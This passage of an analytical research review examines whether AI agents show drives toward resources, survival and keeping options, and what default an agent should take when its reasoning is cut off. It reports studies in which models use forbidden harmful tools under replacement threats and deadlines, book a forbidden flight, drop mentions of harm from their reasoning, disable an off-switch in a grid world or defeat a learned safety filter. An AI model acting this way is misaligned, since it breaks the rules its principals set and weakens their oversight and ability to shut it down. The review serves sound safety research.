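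This experiment measures self-control. It provides little evidence about the effect of turning reasoning on or off, because the agents wrote down their thoughts in both conditions and could use the optional tool whenever they liked. The reward for waiting is twice the reward for giving in, so an agent that pursued only reward would wait even without a drive toward operability or option preservation. Waiting might look like such a drive because it also keeps the episode running and leaves both rewards available.

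### When only the forbidden route works

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) studied pressure with 979 scenarios in which an agent has a task and two tools meant to complete it. One tool is safe, and the other is harmful. The instructions forbid the harmful tool and describe the damage it would do. The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the error comes from the system behind the tool, not from how it used the tool. The experimenters then send up to twelve increasingly urgent messages, with up to twelve turns after each one.

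Each scenario comes in six versions with different kinds of pressure: time, money, resource deprivation, self-preservation, offers of more power, and hints that nobody is watching. In the time version, the deadline stated in the messages shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour, but the agent gets the same number of turns regardless. In the self-preservation version, the messages progress from rumors that another agent may replace this one to near certainty that it will.

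Twelve models used the harmful tool in an average of 18.6 percent of scenarios without pressure messages and 46.9 percent with them. The rate rose from 2.2 to 10.5 percent for OpenAI's o3 and from 3.7 to 77.8 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models could apparently identify the tool as forbidden, because when asked whether they were allowed to use it, they answered no in more than 99 percent of cases on average.

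Part of the increase may come from repetition. A run with pressure can last thirteen rounds, counting the one before the first message, while a run without pressure lasts one, and a single use of the harmful tool counts as a failure. If o3 had a separate 2.2 percent chance of using the tool in each round, it would do so at least once in 25 percent of its runs, which is more than Sehwag and colleagues observed. The same calculation gives 39 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, about half of what they observed. Both estimates are probably too high because the rounds are not independent. The model's earlier refusals stay in its context, and some scenarios lead to harmful tool use more often than others. Repetition might therefore explain o3's increase but not all of Gemini 2.0 Flash's.

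One group of scenarios involves behavior that resembles the drives at issue: acquiring resources, copying oneself and surviving, which Sehwag and colleagues call self-proliferation. Under pressure, o3 chose the harmful tool in 8.8 percent of these scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 90.5 percent. But the tool was also the only way to complete the task, so an agent with no interest in resources or survival would have had the same reason to use it. All six kinds of pressure raised the rate, and messages about money and deadlines had much the same effect as threats of replacement. That would be hard to explain if the models used harmful tools mainly to stay in operation.

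Giving the harmful tools innocent names raised the rate for o4-mini under pressure from 15.8 to 59.3 percent, although the tools did the same things and the warnings remained. One of these tools forcibly raised access rights to read a log. If its name suggested an ordinary setting, a model might use such a tool without any drive to collect access rights, because it had paid too little attention to the warning.

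Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, also put agents in situations where following the rules meant failing the task. In one case, an agent was told in urgent language to get a traveler to Tokyo by nine in the morning without using a plane. It searched for trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, confirmed that no permitted route would work, then decided to book a flight as an exception. When the urgent language was left out, the agent met the same obstacle but answered that no permitted route existed.

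Jiang and Tang mainly measure the average share of applicable rules that an agent follows at each step. Under high pressure, it fell from 0.711 to 0.545 for GPT-4o and from 0.692 to 0.468 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o reached its goal more often under pressure, so general failure alone does not explain its rule-breaking. When Jiang and Tang hid the urgent messages and failed attempts from the part of the agent that planned, Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop shrank from 0.224 to 0.125. This suggests that what the planner learns about its situation causes much of the effect.

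Jiang and Tang conclude that advanced reasoning speeds up the decline, but their evidence is weak. When they had GPT-4o criticize its own plan before acting, the decline grew from 0.166 to 0.180. With Qwen3-32B, the same step reduced it from 0.130 to 0.122. They also report that stronger models wrote more elaborate justifications, but GPT-4o judged those justifications, including its own. Jiang and Tang acknowledge that the stakes in their scenarios existed only in text, so an agent that handles real money or equipment might behave differently.

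### When the agent itself has something to gain or lose

*GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) gives a model the role of an employee who has to decide whether to follow a company rule, break it to meet a business goal, or pass the decision to a superior. For example, a large customer will leave unless the company adds a feature that its rules do not allow. Each of the 200 basic situations has five variants that add a reason to break the rule. The reasons are a business advantage, a risk in following the rule, an ethical appeal, a word from someone in authority, and a personal reward, but none is a time limit.

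GPT-5 passed the decision upward in 31.3 percent of cases without any added reason, and in 54.0 to 72.0 percent with one. So pressure does not always push a model toward breaking rules, at least when it can ask someone. In PropensityBench, the safe alternative was to keep trying a broken tool or give up. It isn't obvious how passing decisions upward relates to the drives. Handing over a decision gives up some control, which is the opposite of seeking power, but it also delays a step that may be hard to undo, which is one way of keeping options open.

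Personal reward is the closest thing to a resource for the agent in this benchmark. In the example, keeping the customer earns a bonus and an almost certain promotion. Such pressure raised the share of people who broke the rule from 10.9 to 20.1 percent, but GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss broke it in only 0.6 to 4.0 percent of cases. Gemma 3 and Qwen-3, which broke rules readily without pressure, did so less often when they stood to gain. Kawarada and colleagues suggest that training after the initial stage discourages self-serving behavior.

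That may be right, but a language model has no use for a bonus. It might also recognize a bribe as a standard test of honesty, while extra computing time or access rights might tempt it without looking like a test. A model wrote the situations, originally in Japanese, and the three fixed choices leave out responses such as negotiating with the customer.

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) used a direct threat to the agent. Agents chose memes to post in a simulated online market and earned karma points when a post did well. Some memes were harmful, for instance because they dehumanized a group of people, and the instructions warned that moderators might remove such posts. In the high-pressure condition, an agent could keep taking part only if it earned enough karma.

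This threat raised the share of harmful choices in all ten models, by 14.83 percentage points on average. The rate for GPT-5.1 rose from 39.13 to 60.87 percent. Those rates match 9 and 14 harmful choices out of 23, so results for single models may depend on only a few decisions. The average over ten models is more reliable, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 10.40 to 19.26 points.

The harmful memes earned less on average once removals were counted, but they could still make sense for an agent that needed to reach a target. Suppose an agent needs 100 points in its final round to survive. A safe post always earns 60, and a risky one earns 110 three times out of ten and nothing otherwise. The risky post earns only 33 points on average, but it gives the agent its only chance of surviving. Many of the harmful choices could be such bets, but agents made them from the first round onward,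 before they could know whether they were falling behind. That fits better with a general belief that offensive posts do well.

Another experiment by Sakib and colleagues is more direct evidence against a drive for survival. They had the model advise a client, with no stake of its own. If harmful choices had come from a wish to survive, they should have become less common, but they became more common in all three models tested, by an average of 9.1 points. Yet in a separate comparison, they concluded that the rule about elimination raised the rate of harmful choices more than the reward or the threatening language did. Both results could be explained if models treat the rule as part of a task they are trying to do well, whoever stands to lose. That would be ordinary pursuit of a goal, with continued participation as a means to it.

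The agents did change what they wrote. GPT-5.1 mentioned harm or risk before every harmful choice in the normal condition, but before only 42.86 percent of them under the threat. The models called 81 of 92 memes harmful when they judged them outside the market, but mentioned harm for only 49 of the same memes when they chose under pressure. The models seem to have been able to recognize the harm, but they often left it out of their reasoning when recognizing it would have interfered with the goal.

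### Does reasoning build a drive or restrain one?

Cutting a model's reasoning short could weaken its instrumental drives if the model has to reason its way to them, as in the arguments of Bostrom and Omohundro. But if training has built the drives into the model's immediate responses and reasoning normally suppresses them, cutting it short could make them stronger.

The agent on its way to Tokyo fits the first possibility well. It decided to break the rule only after several searches had shown that nothing else would work. If a program had forced an answer after the first search, the agent might not yet have had a reason to book the flight. In PropensityBench, models most often justified using a harmful tool by saying that the task required it, which is also a conclusion a model can reach by reasoning. The higher rates of harmful answers in Qwen3 with thinking on also point this way, though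 there the model was doing what a user asked, not pursuing something for itself.

The same Qwen3 results offer some support for the other possibility. If the models refuse more often without reasoning, training has stored a response that works without it. Here the stored response was good, because developers had trained the models to refuse. The classifier that predicted refusals from the first token is further evidence that a model's quick response can contain a good deal of what training taught it. If training on many jobs taught a model to request access rights as a first step, the model might store that in the same way, but experiments on refusal can't show whether it does.

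A stored drive would make a cut-off dangerous only if reasoning normally corrected the drive. Of the four models Ri and colleagues tested, GPT-OSS-20B comes closest to this pattern, since it complied with more harmful prompts when it did not think. But it also refused more harmless prompts when it did think, so reasoning seems to have made it more cautious in general without improving its judgment. In all four models, reasoning made no difference for most prompts. If instrumental drives behave like refusals, a cut-off might usually make no difference either, and any drive in the quick response would also appear in the considered one.

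A fast reaction to pressure doesn't show that a model acted without reasoning. In PropensityBench, more than 90 percent of the harmful tool uses by GPT-4o and Qwen3 8B came in the next action after a new message, but a model can reason at length before that action. The agents in MemeEconomy chose harmful memes from the first round, but they wrote down their beliefs and priorities before every choice. Neither experiment limited reasoning, so neither shows what the models would have done without it.

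Cutting a model's reasoning short could weaken one drive and leave another intact. An agent that has requested extra access at the start of thousands of training jobs may do so again without reasoning, so a cut-off could leave its tendency to gather resources unchanged. If the same agent learns for the first time that an update will shut it down at noon, it may need several steps of reasoning to see that the update would interrupt its work, so a cut-off could weaken its tendency to protect its own operation. A test of one tendency would then be a poor guide to the other.

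None of these seven studies compared the same model's choices with and without reasoning when it was offered a choice about shutdown or about resources it did not need. Such a test could distinguish the explanations if the prompt contained no threat or deadline. If the model has to reason its way to the drive, it should choose the unneeded resource less often the earlier a program cuts off its reasoning. If reasoning restrains a stored drive, the model should choose the resource more often with earlier cuts. If the model's quick response already determines its choice, the rate should stay about the same at every cut.

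## Is doing nothing, or halting, a neutral default?

Designers who don't trust a learned default can replace it with a fixed one, the simplest being to do nothing. There is a strong case for it. Anyone can read the rule in the code and know what the agent will do at every cut-off, whereas a learned default may need testing in thousands of situations. Training can't put a preference into the rule. Doing nothing also avoids carrying out half of a harmful plan if the agent's unfinished reasoning was heading toward one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses the same idea in a method for supervising AI agents. The agent falls back on a cautious action, such as doing nothing, when its overseers' concerns accumulate.

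"Doing nothing" can mean defaulting to a no-op or to a halt. After a no-op, the agent stays on and keeps whatever it holds. An agent that halts ends its activity, but it doesn't necessarily release what it holds or hand over its work.

"Neutral" has several meanings too. A default might be neutral because the world goes on as if the agent were absent (the absence test), because the agent's ability to reach other goals doesn't change (the ability test), or because the choice doesn't depend on what the agent would gain (the gain test). A default often passes one of these tests and fails another.

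### An agent that rents servers

Suppose an agent rents servers to run computing jobs for a company. On Friday evening it holds eight, at $2 an hour each. Five are running a user's job, which has taken 20 hours so far, needs four more and writes no results until it finishes. The other three are idle, including one that the agent rented a minute ago. A cut-off ends the agent's reasoning before it decides what to do next, and nobody plans to check on it until Monday morning, 60 hours later.

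If the default is a no-op, the job finishes that night, but all eight leases run through the weekend. The agent still has all its servers on Monday, and the leases cost $960, of which the job needed only $40.

If the default is to repeat the last action, the agent rents a ninth server, which adds $120 to the bill by Monday. If the program applies the default again every hour, the agent rents 60 extra servers over the weekend, which adds $3,660.

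A halt that releases everything stops the charges immediately, but it kills the user's job, losing 20 hours of work that cost $200.

The agent could also hand over to an engineer by saving a snapshot of the running job, listing what it holds and messaging her. If she answers within an hour, she can release the three idle servers and let the job finish, for a total cost of $46. If she doesn't answer, the leases keep running, as they would after a no-op.

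### As if the agent were absent

To apply the absence test, someone has to decide when the absence begins. Researchers ran into this problem while trying to stop agents from causing side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this reward at each step:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

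Here r is the ordinary reward, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far the actual state is from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. They tried three baselines.

The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the agent began. A penalty measured against it covers changes that the agent had nothing to do with, which gives the agent a reason to prevent them. In one toy world, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt toward a hungry customer. Krakovna and colleagues tested three measures of difference, and with two of them the agent learned to take the sushi off the belt, although this didn't get it to its goal any sooner.

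The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing from the start. An earlier version by Armstrong and Levinstein supposes that nobody ever switched the agent on. Both versions remove the agent's reason to stop the customer from eating the sushi, because the customer would have eaten it anyway, but they can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. In another toy world, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a difference from the baseline at every later step. With most versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected its reward and put it back on the belt.

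*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. It compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so the agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase and has no reason to undo the rescue. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, the agent using the stepwise baseline avoided both the stolen sushi and the broken vase.

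These baselines lead to opposite actions on the servers. If the agent had never run, the company would have no leases from it, so releasing everything comes closest to that baseline, although it can't recover the user's lost day. If the baseline assumes instead that the agent stops acting at the cut-off, the leases continue, and the no-op matches it exactly. An agent with the full inaction baseline might even delete the user's finished results, much as the other agent broke the vase it had rescued.

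Under the stepwise baseline, an agent also receives no penalty for any effect that doing nothing would have had. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. An agent that spills coffee in the car would receive no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. They suggest comparing the agent with one that follows the road, but such a baseline is hard to define without knowing the task. The problem is worse for a timeout default. If the default is a no-op, the car actually leaves the road, and the stepwise baseline still counts this as no effect.

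### Keeping other goals within reach

The ability test compares what the agent could still achieve after each action. Krakovna and colleagues measure this by relative reachability:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

S is the set of all states. R(x; s) lies between 0 and 1 and is higher the more easily the agent can get from x to s. The formula gives the average loss of access to states compared with the baseline, ignoring gains.

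Turner and colleagues use goals instead of states, in a method called attainable utility preservation. Their reasoning is that designers may give an agent the wrong reward by mistake, so the agent should stay able to pursue the right one after a correction. Since nobody knows in advance what the right one is, they choose a set of auxiliary reward functions to stand in for it. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward of kind i that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then pursues that goal as well as it can. The penalty is

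PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

The agent receives its ordinary reward minus λ · PENALTY/SCALE, where λ is the penalty's weight and SCALE is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, no-op). Even randomly generated auxiliary functions made Turner and colleagues' agents more careful, and in one test five were enough.

If we put the no-op itself into the formula, every term becomes Qᵢ(s, no-op) − Qᵢ(s, no-op), so the penalty is zero. Turner and colleagues intended this, and it is useful when an agent should always have an unpenalized way to avoid side effects. But we can't use the penalty to test whether the no-op is neutral, because the formula is based on the assumption that it is.

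Suppose there is one auxiliary goal for the server agent, and its Q-value is the number of servers the agent holds after acting, ignoring any it might rent later. The no-op leaves the agent with eight servers and has a penalty of 0. Renting another server has a penalty of 1, and releasing all eight has a penalty of 8. Releasing only the three idle servers, as the company would want, has a penalty of 3, which is three times the penalty for renting a server that nobody needs. An agent that already holds too many servers can therefore keep them all without penalty.

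Counting only losses or only gains would not solve this, and Turner and colleagues had a good reason to count both. Suppose people are about to shut the agent down, and doing nothing would let them. Hiding would increase what the agent could later achieve, so a penalty on losses alone would not penalize hiding. Turner and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where an episode ended early unless the agent disabled an off-switch. The agent left the switch alone under the full method, even though it then couldn't reach its goal, but disabled it under relative reachability and under a version of the penalty that counted only losses. Krakovna and colleagues found the same difference with the inaction baseline, though they warn that penalizing gains also makes it harder for an agent to bring about changes that people want.

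The comparison has to cover enough future steps. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step that the agent stays on, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. Disabling it now is worth 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Doing nothing now is worth γ/(1 − γ), because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. With γ = 0.996, as in the experiments, these values are 250 and 249, so the penalty is only 1. The full method avoids this small penalty by comparing what happens after several steps of doing nothing, when the agent has either been shut down or stayed on. A timeout default also has to be judged over a long enough period, because one more minute of idle leases is trivial, but a cut-off on Friday evening can lead to a whole weekend of idle leases.

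This penalty is large when the agent halts but would otherwise have stayed on. In Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could not pursue any auxiliary goal. The penalty for finishing therefore equaled SCALE, and the reward for finishing was 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never finished. An observer might conclude that it had a drive to keep running, although the cause was a penalty meant to make it cautious.

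The result reverses if the agent would lose its resources by doing nothing. Suppose each server lease lapses after an hour unless the agent renews it. Doing nothing then leaves the agent with no servers, so the penalty is 0 for letting the leases lapse and 8 for renewing all eight. The company can change which behavior counts as neutral without changing the agent. But hourly leases would stop the user's job before it finished, so the company would do better to match each lease to the expected length of its job, with some time to spare.

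### What the agent stands to gain

The gain test concerns how an action comes about. A choice passes if it would stay the same when the agent's own gain changed and everything that matters to the task stayed fixed:

P(a | x, g) = P(a | x, g′) for every action a

Here x is everything relevant to the task, and g and g′ are two different gains for the agent in resources, operability or options. For example, an idle server might hold nothing, or it might hold a spare copy of the agent that the company has said no job needs. If the agent keeps the server more often when it holds the copy, the choice fails. Similarly, Turner and colleagues want an agent to have a reason to accept shutdown but no reason to cause it.

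In practice, it is difficult to vary g without varying x. More servers usually help with the task as well as with everything else the agent could do, so a change in the agent's choices may be sensible. The spare copy is a cleaner test because it has no use in the task.

A fixed default always passes the gain test, because the agent does the same thing whatever it would gain. In that sense, a no-op contains no learned preference. But a fixed rule to rent another server at every cut-off would also pass. The test can rule out a drive in the choice of action, but it can't show that the action is harmless or that the agent won't accumulate resources.

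| Default | World as if the agent were absent | Penalty for changed ability | Unaffected by the agent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | Yes, if the absence starts at the cut-off | 0 | Yes |
| Repeat the last action | No | 1 | Only if the last action was |
| Halt and release everything | Nearly, if the agent had never run | 8 | Yes |
| Save the job and hand over | No, since an engineer gets a message | 0 at first, up to 8 if she takes the servers | Yes with a fixed message, perhaps not with a learned one |

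The last entry matters if a language model writes the message, because a model with a drive to acquire resources could describe the idle servers as necessary, and the engineer might believe it.

With the right baseline, the no-op passes every test in the table but still wastes $920. It may be more useful to compare each option with what the task needs, which is five servers for four more hours. By that standard, the no-op keeps three servers too many that night and eight too many after the job ends, while the halt releases five too soon. This comparison requires knowledge of the task, as Krakovna and colleagues' road-following baseline would, so nobody can build it into a general formula.

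### When waiting is the wrong move

Doing nothing can fail because the environment keeps changing, as it did for the frog that stood still in traffic. *Realtime-Bench* tested 12 recent models on 50 games and web tasks that kept running while the models reasoned. The best run succeeded on 44 percent of the 50. A judge model read the records of the failures and assigned a main cause to 2,326 of them.

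In 13.0 percent, the model acted when it should have waited or waited when it should have acted. In the driving game *Highway 404*, GPT-6 Astra saw a gap in the road approaching, with free pavement to the right, but chose to wait one second and crashed. The published figures don't separate the two mistakes, so we can't tell from them which is more common.

Three models that answer quickly, with no setting for how much to reason, made this mistake more often. Misjudging whether to act accounted for 26.1 percent of their failures. Part of the difference is that these models almost never fail by thinking too long, so other causes make up a larger share. But even when failures from thinking too long are excluded for all 12 models, misjudging whether to act makes up only 16 percent of the rest. Quick learned responses may therefore be unreliable for deciding whether doing nothing is safe.

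Another 19.0 percent of failures came from reasoning that used up the time the model needed to act. When a model produced no valid action, the test program entered "wait" for it, a no-op default that often means losing in tasks with a deadline.

A default that carries out an earlier decision can fail too. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) compared three conditions for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In the first, the screen waited while the agent reasoned. In the second, the agent saw the screen change, but the program still accepted an answer that had been right at the start. In the third, an answer counted only if it was right when it arrived.

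One task was to click a moving balloon, and another was to respond to a trading signal that reversed after two seconds. An agent built on Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in every trial under the first two conditions and in none under the third condition, although it met the deadline. Its click landed where the balloon had been, and its trade followed the old signal. In another task, the agent found the right notification to click but took 5.3 seconds, and the notification disappeared after four.

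Chen and Wang also compared ways to handle an action the agent had chosen but not yet carried out. When the balloon moved at two pixels a second, keeping the original click always worked, and restarting the reasoning always failed because it took too long. At four pixels a second, both failed every time. Keeping the decision to click and updating only the position worked at both speeds and took about a thousandth of a second.

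These agents had finished reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show what they would do if cut off mid-reasoning. It suggests that a default which completes a pending action should at least check the target's current position. The trading signal is a harder case, because updating a position can't turn a decision to buy into a decision to sell. Doing nothing would also fail that task, but in a real market it would avoid placing the wrong trade.

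### A fallback that did harm

A fallback meant for safety can also make things worse. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too, then moved forward in a pullover maneuver and dragged her about 20 feet. The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes these events in an investigation report for the two companies, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

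The taxi had already stopped once. According to Fortune (2024), it wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over with the woman pinned underneath. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the engineering firm Exponent found the taxi had also failed to detect where the woman was and had got its own position wrong. Without these errors it would have made an emergency stop. The woman was injured but survived.

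Cruise later recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, quotes the company's explanation that the software could make a car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed where it was. Cruise says the taxi would not have moved with the updated software.

No time limit cut off the taxi's planning here, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the car had a learned drive. Pulling over is often sensible after a minor collision, because a car standing in traffic may cause another one. But the car misjudged this collision and so responded wrongly, which can happen with any rule that depends on what the car detects, even one that people can read in advance.

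The accident supports the case for inaction, since doing nothing after the first stop would have spared the woman the dragging. Doing nothing a few seconds earlier would not have helped, because a no-op leaves a moving car moving, and stopping it takes a command to brake.

### Choosing a default

A no-op is suitable when waiting loses little and a wrong action would be hard to undo. The stopped taxi was in this position, and so is an agent still deciding which files to delete. A no-op is a poor choice for an agent that must keep acting to avoid an accident or that holds expensive resources with no expiry date.

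Repeating the last action can work for steady control, such as following a road, if each step is small and the agent will soon decide again. It is unsuitable for actions that spend money, delete something or acquire more resources, because several cut-offs in a row would multiply the effect.

A halt that releases everything makes sense when the agent holds costly or dangerous resources and someone can restart the work from a saved copy. Without a saved copy, the choice depends on how soon a person will look. Redoing the user's job from the beginning would cost $240, while leaving all eight servers on costs $16 an hour. If we ignore the user's delay, the no-op is cheaper than the halt only if someone checks within 15 hours. If the servers could do serious damage unattended, 15 hours would be far too long.

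A handover is suitable only when a person can take over in time. An engineer can deal with idle servers on a Friday night, but nobody could have taken the wheel in *Highway 404* during the second or so before the crash. Even with a good handover, the agent still needs another default to follow until someone answers, and in case nobody does.

For the servers, the best of these defaults is for the agent's program to save the job, message the engineer, release the idle servers at once, and release the other five when the job ends. This costs $40 even if she never replies. The program has to know which servers the job needs, and at the cut-off it is too late to work that out. The agent can record this earlier, when it rents each server, and a simple program can follow the record. But if a learned model writes the record, a drive toward resources could affect what it writes. For instance, the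 model might list an idle server as one that the job needs.

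## How can a default be trained to stay neutral?

A fixed default can't learn a drive, but it also can't identify which of eight servers a job still needs. A learned default can do this, but its training must not also give it a general pull toward servers. To prevent that pull, designers can change the mix of training tasks, choose the default's inputs and the behavior it copies, score it separately from the planner, or limit it with rules outside the network. They also have to consider the planner, which may learn to avoid being cut off.

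### Training on jobs where the resource is useless

The delivery robot learned to charge by default because three of its four jobs called for charging. Its designers could add jobs where charging is useless, but a few such jobs may not be enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, explains why and tests a remedy.

Ordinary training raises an agent's average reward over a fixed mix of tasks. Suppose extra keys are useless in one training maze out of a thousand, and an agent that hoards them there earns 0.5 instead of 1. Its average loss is 0.0005, so training may end without correcting the habit. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove, for rewards between 0 and 1, that if the share of such mazes is no larger than the average loss allowed at the end of training, an agent can pursue the wrong goal in every maze and still count as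 fully trained.

The remedy uses regret, which is the best expected reward in a maze minus the reward the agent earns there. The hoarding agent has a regret of 0.5 in the rare mazes and about zero in the others. A program called the adversary selects the mazes with the highest regret for training, so the rare mazes keep coming up until the agent stops hoarding. The method is called minimax-regret training because the agent minimizes the largest regret the adversary can find. In theory, an agent within a small margin of this ideal is also within that margin of the best possible reward on any other mix of the same mazes.

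The researchers tested the method in three games with a simulated mouse, including a version of the keys-and-chests experiment by Langosco and colleagues. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key was useful. The rest had 10 keys and 3 chests. The share of training mazes with surplus keys ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten. All the test mazes had surplus keys.

Ordinary training, which picked mazes at random from the mix, produced agents that collected too many keys unless at least about 10 percent of the training mazes had surplus keys. In another game, the mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. Ordinary training again needed the cheese to be elsewhere in about 10 percent of mazes, while every regret-based method succeeded with 1 percent. The most flexible of these methods kept a stock of high-regret mazes and made small random edits to them.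 When a separate algorithm solved each maze to calculate the exact regret, this method held up well in all three games even if only one maze in 100,000 exposed the wrong goal.

Exact regrets are seldom available outside such small games. When the same method had to estimate them, it did worse than ordinary training in keys-and-chests. It estimated regret as the agent's highest score so far in a maze minus its current average. With only three chests, an agent seldom gets a high score by luck, so the estimate can be too low. If a maze offers 3 points but the agent has never earned more than 1 and still averages 1, its estimated regret is 0 and its true regret is 2. The adversary then passes over a maze that could have corrected the agent. Of the three games, keys-and-chests is the most like gathering resources, so this failure is serious for anyone who wants to use the method against a drive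 to gather them.

The adversary must also be able to find or create mazes that expose the wrong goal, and the reward in those mazes must be correct. For the robot, this would require a simulator that can produce jobs with a full battery (to cover resources), jobs after which there is nothing left to do (operability), and junctions where waiting gains nothing (option preservation).

The mouse chose every move in a single pass through a network, with no planner to interrupt, so using this method on a timeout default is still a proposal. At a minimum, designers would have to change the method to measure the regret of the default acting alone instead of the complete agent's. If the planner usually corrects the default's mistakes, the complete agent has almost no regret on jobs where the default heads for the charger needlessly, so the adversary won't select those jobs.

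Minimax-regret training could even strengthen a pull toward resources if the default can't distinguish between jobs. Suppose the penalties are, as before, 100 for running flat and 4 for a useless trip to the charger. A default that charges with probability *p* has a regret of 100(1 − *p*) on jobs that need the charge and 4*p* on the others. Training minimizes the larger of the two regrets, which is smallest when they are equal, at *p* = 100/104, so the default learns to charge about 96 percent of the time.

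The agent would charge first even if only one job in a thousand needed the charge. Ordinary training on that mix of jobs would teach it to skip the charger, because never charging loses 0.1 per job on average and always charging loses about 4. To an observer, charging as a precaution against the worst case would look just like a drive toward energy.

### Choosing what the default sees and copies

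The default can avoid both losses if its input distinguishes the jobs, for example by including the distance to the destination along with the battery level. A note that the planner writes at the start of each job might be enough, but it could be out of date by the cut-off, for instance if someone has blocked a corridor.

Designers could instead hide the resource from the default. A default that can't detect chargers can't pursue them in new places, but it also can't use them in an emergency. This would suit an agent whose default never needs to acquire anything.

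A default can be trained by distillation, in which it learns to imitate another network's choices. Designers could first remove any choice that gathered a resource needlessly. But checking the examples one by one isn't enough, because a default that can't tell the robot's four jobs apart will still average over them and charge too often, even if every example was right for its own job.

A default may also receive the destination and ignore it, as the default network of Moskovitz and colleagues did with its goal cue. To discourage this, designers could train it on pairs of situations that differ only in the destination, with charging necessary in one and useless in the other. A default that ignores the destination can be right in only one situation of each pair, so it would make a clear error that training could correct.

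For a language model, the examples could be decisions it reached after full reasoning and that people then approved. Designers could cut the reasoning after a fifth of its length and train the model to give the same decision from there. This should work if the first fifth contains the relevant facts, or if the model can infer them quickly. Otherwise the model can only guess, and it will tend to learn the most common decision.

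Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention two related approaches. Starace investigated whether training an agent with written task descriptions helps it learn the intended goal. Trinh and colleagues studied ways for an agent to detect that a situation is unfamiliar and ask an expert what to do, with a penalty for asking. An agent seldom has time to ask anyone at a cut-off, but an expert's answers during training could provide vetted examples for the default to copy.

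Vetted copying is also only a proposal for timeout defaults. The nearest experiments, by Galashov and colleagues and by Moskovitz and colleagues, had no time limit.

### Cutting off the planner during training

Vetted examples may come mostly from ordinary situations, but a cut-off can leave an agent in an odd one, such as halfway through replanning a blocked route. Cutting off deliberation at random during training can train the default in such situations. The timing should vary because if every cut-off came after 200 tokens, a language model could learn to decide by token 190, and its default would get no training from the cut-offs.

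Schneider and colleagues did something similar when they trained a model to reason in real time, but they measured success in the game, so their results don't show whether the model's hurried choices became more neutral.

When cut-offs are rare, the default's mistakes have little effect on the average reward. If a cut-off interrupts 2 percent of decisions and each leads to a useless trip of four steps, the average loss is only 0.08 steps per decision. Designers could therefore score the default separately, with an objective such as

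J = E[R] + w · E[R_D − μN]

R is the reward of the complete agent, and R_D is the reward when the default takes over at a random moment. N is the number of resources the default acquires needlessly, μ is the penalty for each such resource, and *w* is the weight on the default's score.

It is hard to decide which charges are needless. One option is to count a charge as needless if the robot finishes the job with enough power to have done without it. But suppose that, without a charge, the robot has a one-in-ten chance of running flat, which is a loss of 100. A trip to the charger is a loss of 4, less than the expected loss of 10 from not charging, so the robot should charge even though nine times out of ten the charge will turn out to be needless. The penalty raises the expected loss from the trip to 4 + 0.9μ. If μ is above about 6.7, the robot will learn to skip a charge it should make.

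Judging the default by the information it had would be fairer. A program could let the planner finish from the same moment and check whether the planner also chooses to charge. This works only if the planner itself has no drive toward chargers.

N also has to include resources that the agent keeps when it takes the default. An agent that already holds eight servers acquires nothing by standing idle, so a penalty on acquisition alone would miss the servers it keeps, a gap much like the one in the attainable-utility penalty. For operability, N could count the steps the agent stays on after its work is done.

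### Rules outside the network

Designers can leave the network unchanged and have an ordinary program determine what happens at a cut-off. Wen and colleagues used such a program in real-time games to apply a fixed action whenever the agent had none ready. A program could also filter a learned default, for instance by blocking any action that would rent another server.

A filter limits a drive's effects but doesn't remove the drive, and an agent that keeps learning may find a way past the filter. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) mentions an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which the filter was a learned model and the agent learned to produce inputs that defeated it. A plain limit on the number of servers would be harder to fool.

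Developers also give models written rules about when to stop. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, requires a model acting on a user's behalf to stay within an agreed scope. The scope covers which subgoals the model may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it must ask for approval. Every scope must include a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the model must stop acting until someone confirms a new scope.

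Unlike a cut-off, which limits how long a model may think about one decision, a shutdown timer limits how long it may act. Both raise the question of what happens when time runs out. If the server agent's timer runs out on a Friday night, the agent stops acting and all eight leases continue. OpenAI partly addresses this by telling models to prepare for an abrupt shutdown before they take irreversible steps, for example by backing up their work and recording how to undo what they have done.

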